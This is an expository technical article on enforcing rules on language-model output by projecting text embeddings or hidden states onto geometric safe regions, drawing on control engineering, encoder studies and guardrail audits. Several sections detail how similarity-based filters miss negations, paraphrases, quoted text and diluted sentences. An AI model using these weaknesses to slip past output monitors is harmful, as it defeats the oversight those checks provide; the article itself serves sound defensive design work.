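# Enforcing rules on generated text with geometric constraints in embedding space

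## The idea and the geometry it uses

Enforcing rules on text geometrically means treating a text as a point in space and a rule as a region the point may not enter. A function turns the text into a vector (a list of numbers), and software checks whether the vector lies in the forbidden region. If it does, a short calculation moves it to the nearest permitted position, and the moved vector must then be converted back into text. Control engineers have used the same correction on robots and vehicles for years. The method is appealing for language because one can calculate the nearest point exactly and prove where it lies, whereas telling a second language model to "make this comply" provides no such proof.

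Written out, the scheme is a round trip.

1. Encode: an encoder E turns the text x into its embedding, the vector z = E(x).
2. Test: compare z with the forbidden region, the set of vectors that the rule excludes. If z lies outside it, the text passes unchanged.
3. Correct: otherwise replace z by P(z), the nearest point of the safe region, which is the set of vectors that satisfy every rule in force. Mathematicians call this replacement projection.
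4. Decode: produce a new text x' whose embedding is P(z), or close to it.

Suppose a bank forbids its chatbot to give investment advice, and the chatbot drafts the reply "Your savings account pays 3 per cent, and you should put the rest in gold." A good correction removes the advice about gold and keeps the interest rate. The new text must satisfy the rule, keep the meaning that the rule permits, and read fluently. Any two of these are easy to achieve without the third. A stock refusal satisfies the rule and is fluent, but leaves out the interest rate. The original draft is fluent and complete, but breaks the rule. A jumble of banking words might have an embedding in the right place, but be unreadable.

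The correction in step 3 guarantees only that P(z) lies in the safe region and that no permitted vector is closer to z. This alone does not meet any of the three demands. The text obeys the rule only if the region matches the rule and the decoded text lands where it should. It keeps its meaning only if distance between vectors tracks difference in meaning. The geometry does nothing to make the text readable. There are finitely many texts of a given length but a continuum of points, so almost every point in the space is not the embedding of any text, which is one reason decoding is hard.

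### Texts as vectors

An encoder is usually a neural network trained so that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that are close together. "The meeting is off" should get a vector near that of "They cancelled the meeting", although the two share only two words. An embedding typically has several hundred to a few thousand numbers. A person cannot normally interpret any single number, because the information is in the position of the whole vector relative to those of other texts.

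The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals their dot product u·v (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1. Cosine similarity is then u·v, and the squared distance between two embeddings is 2 − 2u·v, so a smaller distance always means a higher similarity.

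Commercial software already does the first half of the round trip, embedding text and testing the resulting vector. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* documents a filter that uses cosine similarity to compare the embedding of a prompt with those of allowed and denied phrases before the prompt reaches a language model. The filter can block a prompt that resembles a denied phrase in meaning even if the two share no words. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* describes a similar filter that also screens the model's response. A system that corrects text, rather than only blocking it, must also work out where the vector should go and what text belongs there.

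The model that writes the text also has its own vectors, which matter more in practice than the encoder's. A large language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. To compute these probabilities, the model passes vectors through a stack of layers, each a function that takes in the vectors from the layer below and outputs new ones. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Researchers often use the last token's hidden state to represent the whole text so far, because in this type of model only the last token draws on the entire sequence (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024, *LiSeCo*).

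Most working systems correct the model's hidden states as it generates text, rather than correcting a finished text. This is called steering. The model's remaining layers turn the changed vector into probabilities for the next token, so steering needs no separate decoder and avoids the most awkward step of the round trip, turning a corrected vector back into text. The best-known example is the Safety Polytope from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025). However, steering acts repeatedly on an unfinished answer, and its forbidden region describes the internal states of one particular model. The geometry is the same whether the vector represents a hidden state or a finished text.

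### The nearest permitted point

The simplest safe region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It is defined by a vector w of length 1 and a number τ, and it contains every z with w·z ≤ τ. The number w·z measures how far z reaches in the direction w, so one can think of w as the direction "more investment advice" and of τ as the bank's tolerance. When all embeddings have length 1 and w is the embedding of a denied phrase, w·z is the cosine similarity between z and that phrase, and τ is the highest similarity allowed.

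Suppose z breaks the rule, by an excess of w·z − τ. How far away is the nearest permitted point? Let y be any permitted point. Since w·y ≤ τ,

w·(z − y) = w·z − w·y ≥ w·z − τ.

The left-hand side is the part of the step from y to z that runs along w, and a step is at least as long as any part of it (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with w of length 1). So every permitted point lies at least the excess away from z. One point lies at exactly that distance, namely the one reached by walking from z straight back along w until the excess is gone. A point at the same distance in any other direction would fall short of the wall, so there are no ties. If z obeys the rule already, it should stay where it is, and a maximum takes care of that case:

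z' = z − max(0, w·z − τ) w.

If the vector a in a rule a·z ≤ b does not have length 1, the correction is divided by the squared length of a: z' = z − max(0, a·z − b) a/‖a‖². Skaf (2005) checked this version in a short program based on Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*. For random vectors of ten numbers, the formula and a general-purpose numerical solver agreed to within a millionth.

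A limit on a linear classifier's probability also defines a half-space. Cheng and Amo Alonso train a small classifier, or probe, on a model's hidden states h. The probe computes the probability that the text is toxic as σ(W·h), where W is a vector of learned weights and σ is the sigmoid, an increasing function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They require this probability to be at most p, which restricts h to the half-space W·h ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)). A limit of 50 per cent puts the boundary at W·h = 0, and a limit of 10 per cent puts it at about −2.2. Their correction is the formula above with W in place of a. The guarantee covers the hidden state, and they say that extending it to the generated text requires "rigid assumptions".

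A two-dimensional example shows how the formula can fail with embeddings. Let z = (0.8, 0.6), w = (1, 0) and τ = 0.5. The vector z has length 1 and breaks the rule by 0.3, so the projection is (0.5, 0.6). That point is permitted, but its length is about 0.78. An encoder that scales everything to length 1 never produces such a vector. The natural repair is to stretch it back to length 1.

| Vector | w·z | Length | Permitted? |
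|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 1 | No |
| Projection (0.5, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.78 | Yes, but no text has an embedding of this length |
| Projection, rescaled (0.64, 0.77) | 0.64 | 1 | No |
| Nearest permitted unit vector (0.5, 0.87) | 0.50 | 1 | Yes |

Rescaling the projected vector to unit length undoes part of the correction, and this is not specific to the example. The squared length of the projection is 1 − (w·z)² + τ², which is below 1 for every offending z as long as τ is not negative. Dividing by a length below 1 increases any positive component along w, so for any positive τ the rescaled vector breaks the rule again. For τ = 0 the boundary passes through the origin, and rescaling leaves the vector on it. In the example, repeated rounds of projecting and rescaling bring the component along w to 0.64, 0.55 and 0.51, approaching the limit of 0.5 without reaching it. Software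 that checks compliance before rescaling will approve the projected vector and then output one that breaks the rule.

The right calculation treats the unit length as a constraint from the start. Split z into its part along w and the part at right angles to w, and let u be the direction of the second part, scaled to length 1. The nearest permitted unit vector is

τw + √(1 − τ²) u,

which in the example is (0.5, 0.87). In terms of angles, the original stood at 37 degrees from w, the rule requires at least 60, and the correction turns the vector by the missing 23. It costs more than the flat projection, a distance of 0.40 instead of 0.30.

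### Why the shape of the region matters

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A half-space is convex, and so is any overlap of half-spaces. Such an overlap is often loosely called a polytope, and its flat boundaries are its facets. A ring is not convex, and neither is the space outside a ball.

A convex region has at most one point nearest to z. Suppose it had two, p and q, both at distance d. Their midpoint would also be in the region, because a convex region contains the line segment between any two of its points. But the midpoint's squared distance from z is d² − ‖p − q‖²/4, which is less than d², so p and q could not have been the nearest points. UW-Madison's *Lecture 14 constrained optimization* (2023) reaches the same result with a more general argument. Squared distance from z is a bowl-shaped function that curves upwards in every direction,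 and such a function has exactly one lowest point on a convex region that includes its own boundary.

If a region is not convex, several of its points can tie for nearest to a given vector, as Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Geometric problems*, a chapter of their textbook. *Projection*, a reference page on convex optimization, states that if every point in space has a unique nearest point in a region that includes its boundary, the region must be convex. So if a safe region that includes its boundary is not convex, some vectors have no single smallest correction.

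The obvious example is a forbidden ball. The rule starts from a sentence that nobody should write and forbids every vector within some distance of its embedding, so the safe region is everything outside the ball. For an off-centre vector inside the ball, the nearest safe point lies straight outward along the radius. For the vector at the centre, every point on the surface is equally near, so there is no single nearest safe point to move to. Projection can also push vectors near the centre far apart. With a radius of 0.3, two vectors that lie 0.01 to either side of the centre start 0.02 apart and end up 0.6 apart, on opposite sides of the ball. Projection onto a convex region never increases the distance between two points. With a forbidden ball, two paraphrases of the forbidden sentence could be turned into quite different replies, even though texts this close to the centre are the plainest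 violations and the ones for which a system most needs a reliable correction.

The same problem occurs with unit-length embeddings, even when the boundary is flat. The permitted unit vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, and a straight line between two points on the surface passes through the inside, so the set is not convex. If z equals w, z has no component at right angles to w, so the direction u is undefined and the formula for the nearest unit vector fails. In the two-dimensional example, (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) are then equally close to z, and in three dimensions a whole circle of points is.

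### Unsafe actions in control engineering

The correction comes from work on controlling machines. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) is about using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, on equipment such as a data centre's cooling system. This method is poorly suited to equipment that must never overheat, so the paper adds a "safety layer" after the learning program. The program proposes an action, a vector of numbers such as forces or velocities, and the safety layer makes the smallest change needed to satisfy every limit.

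A small neural network finds the boundary by learning how a sensor's next reading depends on the action. It predicts the next reading as c + g·a, where c is the current reading, a is the action and g is a vector that the network computes from the state of the machine. The rule "the next reading must not exceed C" then becomes g·a ≤ C − c, which defines a half-space in the space of actions. The projection formula, with g as the normal, gives the correction. Because the boundary changes with the state of the machine, the layer recomputes it at every step. The network learned from 1,000 runs of random actions per task, and ten hidden neurons were enough.

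Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball that had to stay inside a box while chasing a target and two with a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls. They trained the program ten times on each task, and with the safety layer it never broke a limit. With the common alternative, a penalty in the program's reward for coming too near a wall, a significant share of runs ended in a violation at every setting they tried. The layer also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing before they could find it.

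They acknowledge that Pham and colleagues had already taken a similar approach in 2017 for a robotic arm, with constraints that experts wrote by hand and a slower iterative solver. The idea has since become a standard component. In *Decision-Making under On-Ramp merge Scenarios by Distributional Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021), for instance, a controller for a car merging into traffic carries out its chosen action if it is safe and otherwise takes the nearest safe one.

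The safety layer's clean record depended on conditions that also matter for text. A projection lands exactly on the boundary, so even a small error afterwards can push the result across it. Dalal and colleagues therefore left a margin by setting their boundary inside the real one. The ball could move between 0 and 1, but corrections began at 0.1 and 0.9. A decoder that only roughly hits its target vector needs a margin for the same reason. They also considered only physical systems in which actions take effect soon, so that correcting one or a few steps ahead is enough. A harmful answer, by contrast, can build up over hundreds of individually harmless tokens.

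The assumption that at most one limit matters at a time is the condition most likely to fail for text. It is reasonable for a ball near a wall, since one wall is usually the closest. It is much less reasonable when one text must obey several rules, and the one-line formula gives wrong answers when it fails. In the earlier example, z = (0.8, 0.6) and the first number may not exceed 0.5. Suppose we add a second rule, (−0.6, 0.8)·z ≤ 0.1. The original vector obeys this rule, with a value of 0, but its projection onto the first half-space, (0.5, 0.6), has a value of 0.18 and breaks it. Projecting that point onto the second half-space gives about (0.55, 0.54), which breaks the first rule again. The nearest point that obeys both rules is the corner (0.5, 0.5), and finding it takes a method that handles them together. This is a quadratic program over a convex region, so a solver can find the one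 right answer. Such methods are routine, but they take more than a line of arithmetic.

Numerail, a recent proposal for AI agents, keeps the control engineer's setting and applies it to the actions a language model takes through other software. Its developer's example is a fictional agent that runs an emergency room. Clinical experts set the bounds: no opioid dose above 0.1 mg per kg per hour, no single decision that reallocates more than 15 per cent of intensive-care beds, and at least two ventilators in reserve. The agent submits its plan as a list of numbers. If the list lies within the bounds, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise, Numerail looks for the smallest correction. A separate program then checks the corrected list against every bound, and if any check fails, the plan does not go ahead. The part that computes the correction can therefore contain errors without endangering anyone, provided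 the checker works and the bounds are right.

In Numerail, the vector is the action itself, so once the dose in the list is 0.1, the pump delivers 0.1 and the round trip ends at step 3. With text, the corrected vector only describes a reply, which a person or a decoder still has to write. The independent check partly carries over. Encoding the new text and testing its embedding again can show that the decoder has crossed the boundary, but not that the boundary is in the wrong place. A doctor can read "0.1 mg per kg per hour" and object to it, but nobody can tell by looking at a boundary in a space of 4,096 unlabelled numbers that it allows advice about gold.

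Distance also works differently in the two settings. When each bound limits a single number, the correction trims that number and leaves the rest alone. When one rule ties several numbers together, such as a joint limit on two sedatives, the smallest correction depends on the units. If one drug is measured in micrograms instead of milligrams, the other drug takes almost all of the cut. A pharmacist can choose sensible units, but in an embedding the encoder's training has fixed the scale of each number. Since nearly every rule there ties all the numbers together, the encoder largely determines which part of the meaning the correction changes.

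## Which vector stands for the text

A correction moves a vector as short a distance as possible, so its effect on the text depends on what distance measures in the chosen space. Designers can choose from four kinds of vector. Suppose a household-advice chatbot must not tell people to mix cleaning products that react with each other. "Mix these two cleaners" breaks this rule, and the user should read "Never mix these two cleaners" instead.

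| Vector | When a system can compute it | What it contains | How text comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the finished text | After the last word | The reply alone | A separate model looks for a text with that embedding, usually with an approximate result |
| Embedding of an unfinished prefix | After every token, with one encoder run each time | The reply so far | The written words are already there, so the vector can only guide the next one |
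| Hidden state at a chosen layer | At every token, with no extra encoder | The reply so far and the user's request | The remaining layers turn it into the next token, never into a whole text |
| Code of a sentence autoencoder | After each complete sentence | One sentence, in enough detail to rebuild it | The autoencoder has its own decoder |

The embedding of the finished text suits rules about the reply itself, because it is computed from the reply alone. But if a user names two cleaners and asks "Can I mix these two?", and the chatbot answers "Yes, go ahead", the reply's embedding contains no information about cleaners. Embedding the question together with the answer adds that information, but a dangerous question then moves the vector towards the forbidden region even when the answer is a warning.

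Embedding the prefix lets a system intervene before the reply is complete, but it may judge the text too early. For example, "Mix these two cleaners" could be an instruction or the start of a warning, "Mix these two cleaners and you will fill the room with poisonous gas." Encoders are also trained mostly on complete sentences and passages, so half a sentence is unusual input for them.

A hidden state works better for "Yes, go ahead" because the last token's state depends on the whole conversation. It is also quick to check. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) read the last token's hidden state at each step and report that the whole check takes under a millisecond. But the request and reply share one vector, so a correction meant to change the answer can also change the model's representation of the question, and a polite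 refusal of a dangerous request may start from nearly the same state as compliance.

A sentence autoencoder has one network that compresses a sentence into a vector and another that rebuilds the sentence from it. Meta's SONAR is the usual example. In *The Semantic Bottleneck*, Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) compared SONAR with two ordinary encoders, ADA and one based on the T5 language model, each paired with a separately trained model that turns vectors back into text. They wanted to use recordings of the brain's magnetic field to reconstruct the sentences a person was hearing, which requires decoding imprecise vectors. Decoding a corrected vector is a similar problem, because the vector is usually not the embedding of any text.

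SONAR rebuilt sentences from their exact vectors best, scoring 0.981 against 0.888 for ADA and 0.813 for T5. With noise added to the vectors, ADA did slightly better than SONAR (0.925 against 0.902), and T5 scored only 0.333. SONAR also had the strongest length bias, with a correlation of 0.819 between a sentence's length and the main directions in which the vectors vary, against 0.432 for ADA, which the team chose. Length bias also matters for enforcement, because if length accounts for much of the distance between sentences, the nearest permitted point may not be the nearest in meaning.

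### How training decides what is close

Most encoders learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Contrastive training raises the similarity of each pair relative to the similarity between the question and other texts. For a question q with the right passage d⁺, a common form of the loss, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, also use, is

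−log [ exp(sim(q, d⁺)/T) / Σ exp(sim(q, d)/T) ].

The sum runs over all the passages in the training batch, including d⁺, and T is a small constant. The loss is low when the right passage is clearly more similar to the question than the others are.

The list of pairs determines which texts count as close, and nothing in this formula refers to truth, permission or danger. "Mix these two cleaners" and "Never mix these two cleaners" are both relevant to the search "combining cleaning products", so training for search moves both towards that query and so towards each other. They move apart only if the training data include examples that treat one as a wrong match for the other. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes encoders on such examples, using contrastive triples that cover negation and hedging and were written by a large language model.

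The loss also doesn't determine the overall level of similarity. With T = 0.05 and a single wrong passage, similarities of 0.8 for the right passage and 0.6 for the wrong one give a loss of about 0.018. Similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same loss, because only the difference matters. A tolerance of τ = 0.5 would forbid both passages in the first case and neither in the second. Landau and colleagues had a related problem with their small dataset. Contrastive training made the right sentence the nearest neighbour but did not necessarily preserve the distances between vectors, so they added further terms to the loss. This is tolerable for search but a bigger problem for projection, which uses the distances themselves.

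Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that cosine similarity can be arbitrary in a stricter sense. They studied linear models that make recommendations from the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector. Multiplying the first number of every item vector by ten and dividing the first number of every user vector by ten leaves every prediction the same but changes the cosines between items. For example, the item vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but after the change they are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Under some training objectives either version is equally good, so the cosine between two items depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. An encoder trained directly on cosine similarity does not have this freedom, although its similarity levels can still shift as described above.

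### Small edits that reverse the meaning

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing most of the words. An encoder that responds mainly to wording will therefore place the reversal too close to the original and the restatement too far from it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) demonstrates this with a headline about a polar bear study that may help fight obesity. Most of the general-purpose encoders tested failed to place a close paraphrase clearly nearer to the headline than the headline's negation.

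Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working "drift guard", a filter meant to flag rewritten instructions that no longer mean the same as the original. It fires when cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none. Their lowest similarity was 0.832. Similarity was 0.9608 between two sentences about patients with chest tightness that were identical except that one said "Withhold the study drug" and the other said "Administer the study drug".

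Changing the threshold would not have helped much. Frias measured AUROC, which here is how often a faithful rewrite scored as more similar to the original than a meaning-breaking one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For negation, the results on two sets of texts were 0.433 and 0.442, slightly worse than guessing. They were 0.160 and 0.067 for changed quantities, and 0.000 and 0.125 for weakening "must" to "should". So the guard did worst on changes to quantities and obligations, which many written rules specify.

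Part of this failure comes from how people write rather than from what encoders represent. To separate the two, Frias built a balanced set of 80 pairs. Each of 20 original instructions had four variants, which kept or reversed the decision in similar or different wording. With wording held constant this way, nine encoder configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815. The two strongest reached 0.79 to 0.90 when a reversal was compared directly with a paraphrase that kept equally many words, so some encoders do represent the difference between withholding and administering a drug.

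Even so, a fixed threshold worked badly for all of them. The best cut-off for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for freely worded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, and a filter has no information about which kind of pair it is comparing. Frias also tried adjusting for the number of shared words, with the adjustment fitted on the 80 balanced pairs. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) was then 75 per cent on one set of the drift guard's test texts, but only 53 per cent on the other, which came from a separate writing session. The study is small, and one author labelled its short, model-generated software and clinical instructions, so the exact figures may not carry over to other material. But the direction of the error suggests that a filter comparing the chatbot's replies with the denied phrase "Mix these two cleaners" is likely to block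 "Never mix these two cleaners", which adds one word, and may pass "Pour both bottles into one bucket", which shares no words with it.

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an easier question in *ALEE*. For each English sentence, they made a version with one change of meaning and checked whether an encoder placed the original or the changed version closer to a translation of the original. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The edits follow the method of *Sentence Smith* (2025), which parses a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph by a rule and generates a new sentence from it. A negation edit adds a "not" to a node of the graph. A role swap exchanges the doer and the receiver, so that "The nurse called the doctor" becomes "The doctor called the nurse". An automatic check removes edits that leave the meaning unchanged.

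The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the 17 encoders, averaged over the 200 languages of a standard translation test set.

| Encoder | Negation | Role swap | Opposite word | More general word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 large instruct | 94.5 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| LaBSE | 89.6 | 90.3 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 88.0 | 82.1 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| Jina v3 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 75.6 | 73.2 |
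| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | 71.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 70.4 |

Negation is the easiest edit for most encoders. Role swaps are harder, probably because they keep nearly all the words. LaBSE, which was trained to distinguish matching translations from deliberately difficult wrong answers, handles role swaps slightly better than negation. It beats the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model at roughly a tenth of the size, which again suggests that the training pairs matter more than scale. Languages with little training data lower all these averages, so an English-only system may do better.

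These results look much better than those of Frias, but the two tests measure different things. Michail and colleagues only require the true sentence to be closer than the altered one, so a similarity of 0.96 against 0.95 counts as a success. A forbidden region has a fixed boundary, and both sentences could easily fall on the same side of it. Michail and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not assess absolute similarity.

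A text can also reject a harmful sentence by quoting it rather than negating it. "The label says to mix these two cleaners, and the label is wrong" contains the forbidden instruction and rejects it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that language-processing systems tend to misclassify posts that quote hateful or false statements in order to oppose them. Online writers often leave out the quotation marks, which are the clearest sign that a statement is quoted. The paper studied classifications rather than distances between embeddings, so it doesn't show how far apart an encoder places a quotation and an endorsement. It does suggest that a region drawn around examples of harmful text will also include many texts that quote such examples to oppose them.

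### One sentence in a long text

An embedding has the same number of entries for a sentence as for a page. Many encoders compute it by averaging the vectors of all the tokens, so each sentence in a long text contributes less. Suppose one sentence in a ten-sentence reply scores 0.8 in the forbidden direction and the other nine score 0.1. If the sentences are equally long, the average is 0.17, far inside a limit of 0.5. (Rescaling the average to length 1 raises the figure, but only slightly if the sentences are otherwise similar.)

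Michail and colleagues measured the loss by changing a single sentence in texts of different lengths. Average accuracy was 9.4 per cent lower for texts of several sentences than for single sentences, and 15.4 per cent lower for paragraphs. On a second collection, it was 16.0 per cent lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. A chatbot's reply can be several times longer than these paragraphs.

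Embedding and testing each sentence separately catches a lone offending sentence but removes context. In "Here is something you should never do. Mix these two cleaners", the second sentence is a violation when read alone, even though the text warns against it. "Take the first bottle. Empty it into the second." gives the forbidden instruction, but neither sentence is objectionable alone. Overlapping windows of a few sentences are a reasonable compromise, though they multiply the number of vectors to check and correct.

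### Negation as a regular movement

An encoder that gives a sentence and its negation very similar vectors may still record the difference between them as a short step in a consistent direction. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found such steps in the text encoders of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a caption moved its vector by 31 per cent of the vector's length. For two vectors of length 1, a step of 0.31 still leaves a cosine of about 0.95, close to the score of the withheld and administered drug. The steps for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.62, whereas random directions would average about zero. A threshold on the cosine between two captions barely detects this step, but a flat boundary placed across it can separate captions with "not" from those without.

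Freenor and Alvarez tested whether such steps are regular enough to predict. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, they treat a change of meaning as an arc on the sphere of unit vectors. For each pair, such as a sentence and its negation, they compute the arc from one embedding to the other. They then rotate the sphere so that the original sentence sits at a fixed reference point, which makes arcs from different sentences comparable, and average the results. To predict the negation of a new sentence with embedding n, they reverse the rotation and follow the average arc:

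v* = expₙ(R(n)ᵀ p).

Here R(n) is the rotation that takes n to the reference point, p is the average arc, and expₙ moves from n along the sphere.

GPT-4.5 wrote 1,000 short sentences in each of seven languages, and a negated, a conditional and a more polite version of each. Across three encoders and all pairings of training and test language, the cosine between the predicted and the actual embedding averaged 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionals and 0.762 for politeness. An arc learned in one language worked fairly well in others. Scores were lower, between 0.62 and 0.74, on SICK, a set of English sentence pairs written and labelled by people.

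These scores need careful interpretation because a sentence and its negation often start out very similar, so a prediction can land near its target without having moved much in the right direction. Freenor and Alvarez show that their arcs perform many times better than random arcs of the same size, but an average displacement without the special rotation did almost as well. The evidence for regularity is therefore stronger than the evidence for rotation. Their test of 1,919 English sentences, about half of them negated, is more useful for enforcement. A classifier based on the method recognised negation with 93.0 per cent accuracy, against 87.2 per cent for the average displacement. The sentences were short and came from the same generator as the training data.

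This makes the cleaners case more promising than cosine similarity alone suggests. An encoder may well preserve the word "never" in a recoverable form, and a boundary trained on labelled examples could then use it. Dilution and quotation would still be problems, and the correction would still be short. If the gap between instruction and warning is only 0.3, a decoding error of that size is enough to turn one into the other.

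### How many rules fit into one vector

Even a perfectly trained encoder is limited by the number of entries in its embeddings. Weller and colleagues prove a lower limit on how many entries an embedding needs for a search engine to be able to return every possible combination of documents. The result also applies to rules, because a search and a half-space both select the texts whose embeddings lie furthest in some direction.

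Take n texts with embeddings of length 1, and suppose that for every group of k texts there is a direction w that separates the group from the rest. The lowest score w·z inside the group must exceed the highest score outside it by at least 2γ, so γ measures the safety margin. Let w and w′ be the directions for two different groups. Some text a is only in the first group and some text b only in the second, so

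w·(a − b) ≥ 2γ and w′·(b − a) ≥ 2γ.

Adding these gives (w − w′)·(a − b) ≥ 4γ. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so w and w′ must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all these directions therefore do not overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions the number of such balls is at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ. There is one for each group of k texts, so

d ≥ log(number of possible groups) / log(1 + 1/γ).

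With γ = 0.1, singling out any 10 of a million texts takes at least 52 dimensions, and singling out any 1,000 takes at least 3,296. For any 1,000 of ten million, the bound is 4,257, more than the 4,096 entries in a hidden state of Llama 3 8B. The number needed in practice is higher. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly instead of computing them from text, singling out any 2 of 100 texts took more than 18 dimensions, although the bound is 4.

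It follows that no encoder of fixed size can support every conceivable rule as a single half-space with a decent margin. Someone who writes a new rule for a ready-made encoder has no guarantee that any direction matches it. The argument depends on the margin γ, since the bound vanishes as γ approaches zero, but a system that moves vectors to a boundary and decodes them imprecisely needs a margin.

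The bound does not show that any particular rule is impossible. Nobody needs a rule for every group of 1,000 texts, and a short list of rules known in advance needs few dimensions. With 14 rules, one could in principle give each its own coordinate, equal to 1/√14 for texts that break the rule and −1/√14 for texts that obey it. Every vector then has length 1, and each rule is a half-space in 14 dimensions, with a gap of about 0.53 between the texts that break it and those that obey it. The hard part is training an encoder to assign those values correctly to new texts, which the theorem does not address. The theorem also covers only single half-spaces, and a region with several facets can pick out groups that a single half-space cannot. It does not cover rules that depend on facts outside the text, such as which two bottles the user is holding.

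### Choosing a layer

A system that uses hidden states still has to pick a layer. Uehara and colleagues trained small classifiers, each with two flat boundaries, on hidden states from several layers of four models, using BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers sorted into 14 categories of harm. They report that accuracy differed by about 8 percentage points between models but only about 3 between layers of the same model, and conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of layer.

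Their full results support this less clearly than the summary suggests. These are the average accuracies over the 14 categories for the three models with a wide range of layers.

| Model | Weakest layer tested | Best layer tested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 81.2% (layer 4) | 89.0% (layer 28) | 7.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B, instruction-tuned | 91.0% (layers 4 and 24) | 98.5% (layer 30) | 7.5 points |
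| Qwen3.5 9B, base version | 92.8% (layer 12) | 95.6% (layers 4 and 20) | 2.8 points |

The 3-point figure fits only the base version, which has not been trained further to follow instructions. In the two instruction-tuned models, choosing a poor layer lowers accuracy by about as much as the reported difference between models. A classifier with 91 per cent accuracy makes six times as many errors as one with 98.5 per cent.

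Later layers did better in the smaller tuned model, and the trend was strong. The trend was weaker in the larger tuned model, just short of statistical significance, and absent in the base version. Uehara and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may concentrate information about safety in the later layers. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models in one family. The researchers used layer 32 of the 9B model for their remaining experiments, although layer 30 had scored higher, because they had already completed some of that work when the comparison finished.

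All of these figures measure how well a classifier recognises harmful text of the kind it was trained on. The best layer for detecting a violation may be a poor place to correct it. Layer 32 is the last in the 9B model, so a change there affects the next-token probabilities almost directly. A change at an earlier layer passes through more of the network, which gives it more influence on the text but makes the outcome harder to predict.

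## Drawing the forbidden region

To turn a rule such as "Never tell people to mix cleaning products that react with each other" into a boundary in a space of vectors, someone has to collect texts that break the rule and texts that obey it, compute their vectors and fit a surface between the two groups. The designer chooses the type of surface, and the examples determine where it goes. These are the usual types, from least to most flexible.

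| Shape | A vector z is forbidden when | What has to be chosen or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | ‖z − c‖ < r | A centre c, usually the vector of an example text, and a radius r |
| Half-space | w·z > τ | A direction w and a limit τ |
| Polytope (the safe region) | wₖ·z > τₖ for at least one facet k | A direction and a limit for every facet |
| Cone | (z − a)·w > ‖z − a‖ cos α | A tip a, an axis w of length 1 and an angle α |
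| Neural network | N(z) > 0 | All the weights of the network N |

Defining a ball takes only one forbidden sentence, whose embedding is the centre, and a radius r. If all embeddings have length 1, an embedding lies within r of the centre exactly when its cosine similarity with the centre is above 1 − r²/2. Commercial filters that compare prompts with denied phrases therefore use balls, and a similarity threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a radius of 1.

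A ball can misclassify texts because it weighs every difference from the example equally. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, which record how much a text is about cleaning products, whether it recommends or warns, and how much it is about pouring things into buckets. "Mix these two cleaners" might be (0.99, 0.15, 0), "Never mix these two cleaners" (0.99, −0.15, 0) and "Pour both bottles into one bucket" (0.70, 0.15, 0.70). The warning is 0.30 away from the forbidden sentence and the dangerous paraphrase is 0.76 away, so no ball centered on the forbidden sentence excludes the paraphrase and allows the warning. A half-space with w = (0, 1, 0) and τ = 0 separates the warning from the two dangerous sentences. Real embeddings do not have a separate number for each property, but w can point in any direction, including one that matches no text's embedding.

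A polytope suits a list of prohibitions because a text follows the rules only if it is on the safe side of every facet. It fails when safe texts surround a forbidden group, since any facet that cuts off the group also cuts off some safe texts.

A cone can forbid a narrower region than a half-space. It contains the vectors within an angle α of its axis, measured from its tip, and at α = 90° it becomes a half-space. But the space outside a narrower cone is not convex, so a vector on the axis has no single nearest safe point.

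A neural network can represent almost any boundary, including one that encloses several separate regions. There is no general formula for the nearest point on such a boundary, so a program has to search for it in small steps and may stop at a point that is nearer than those around it but not the nearest overall. Some steering systems still use such a network as their control barrier function.

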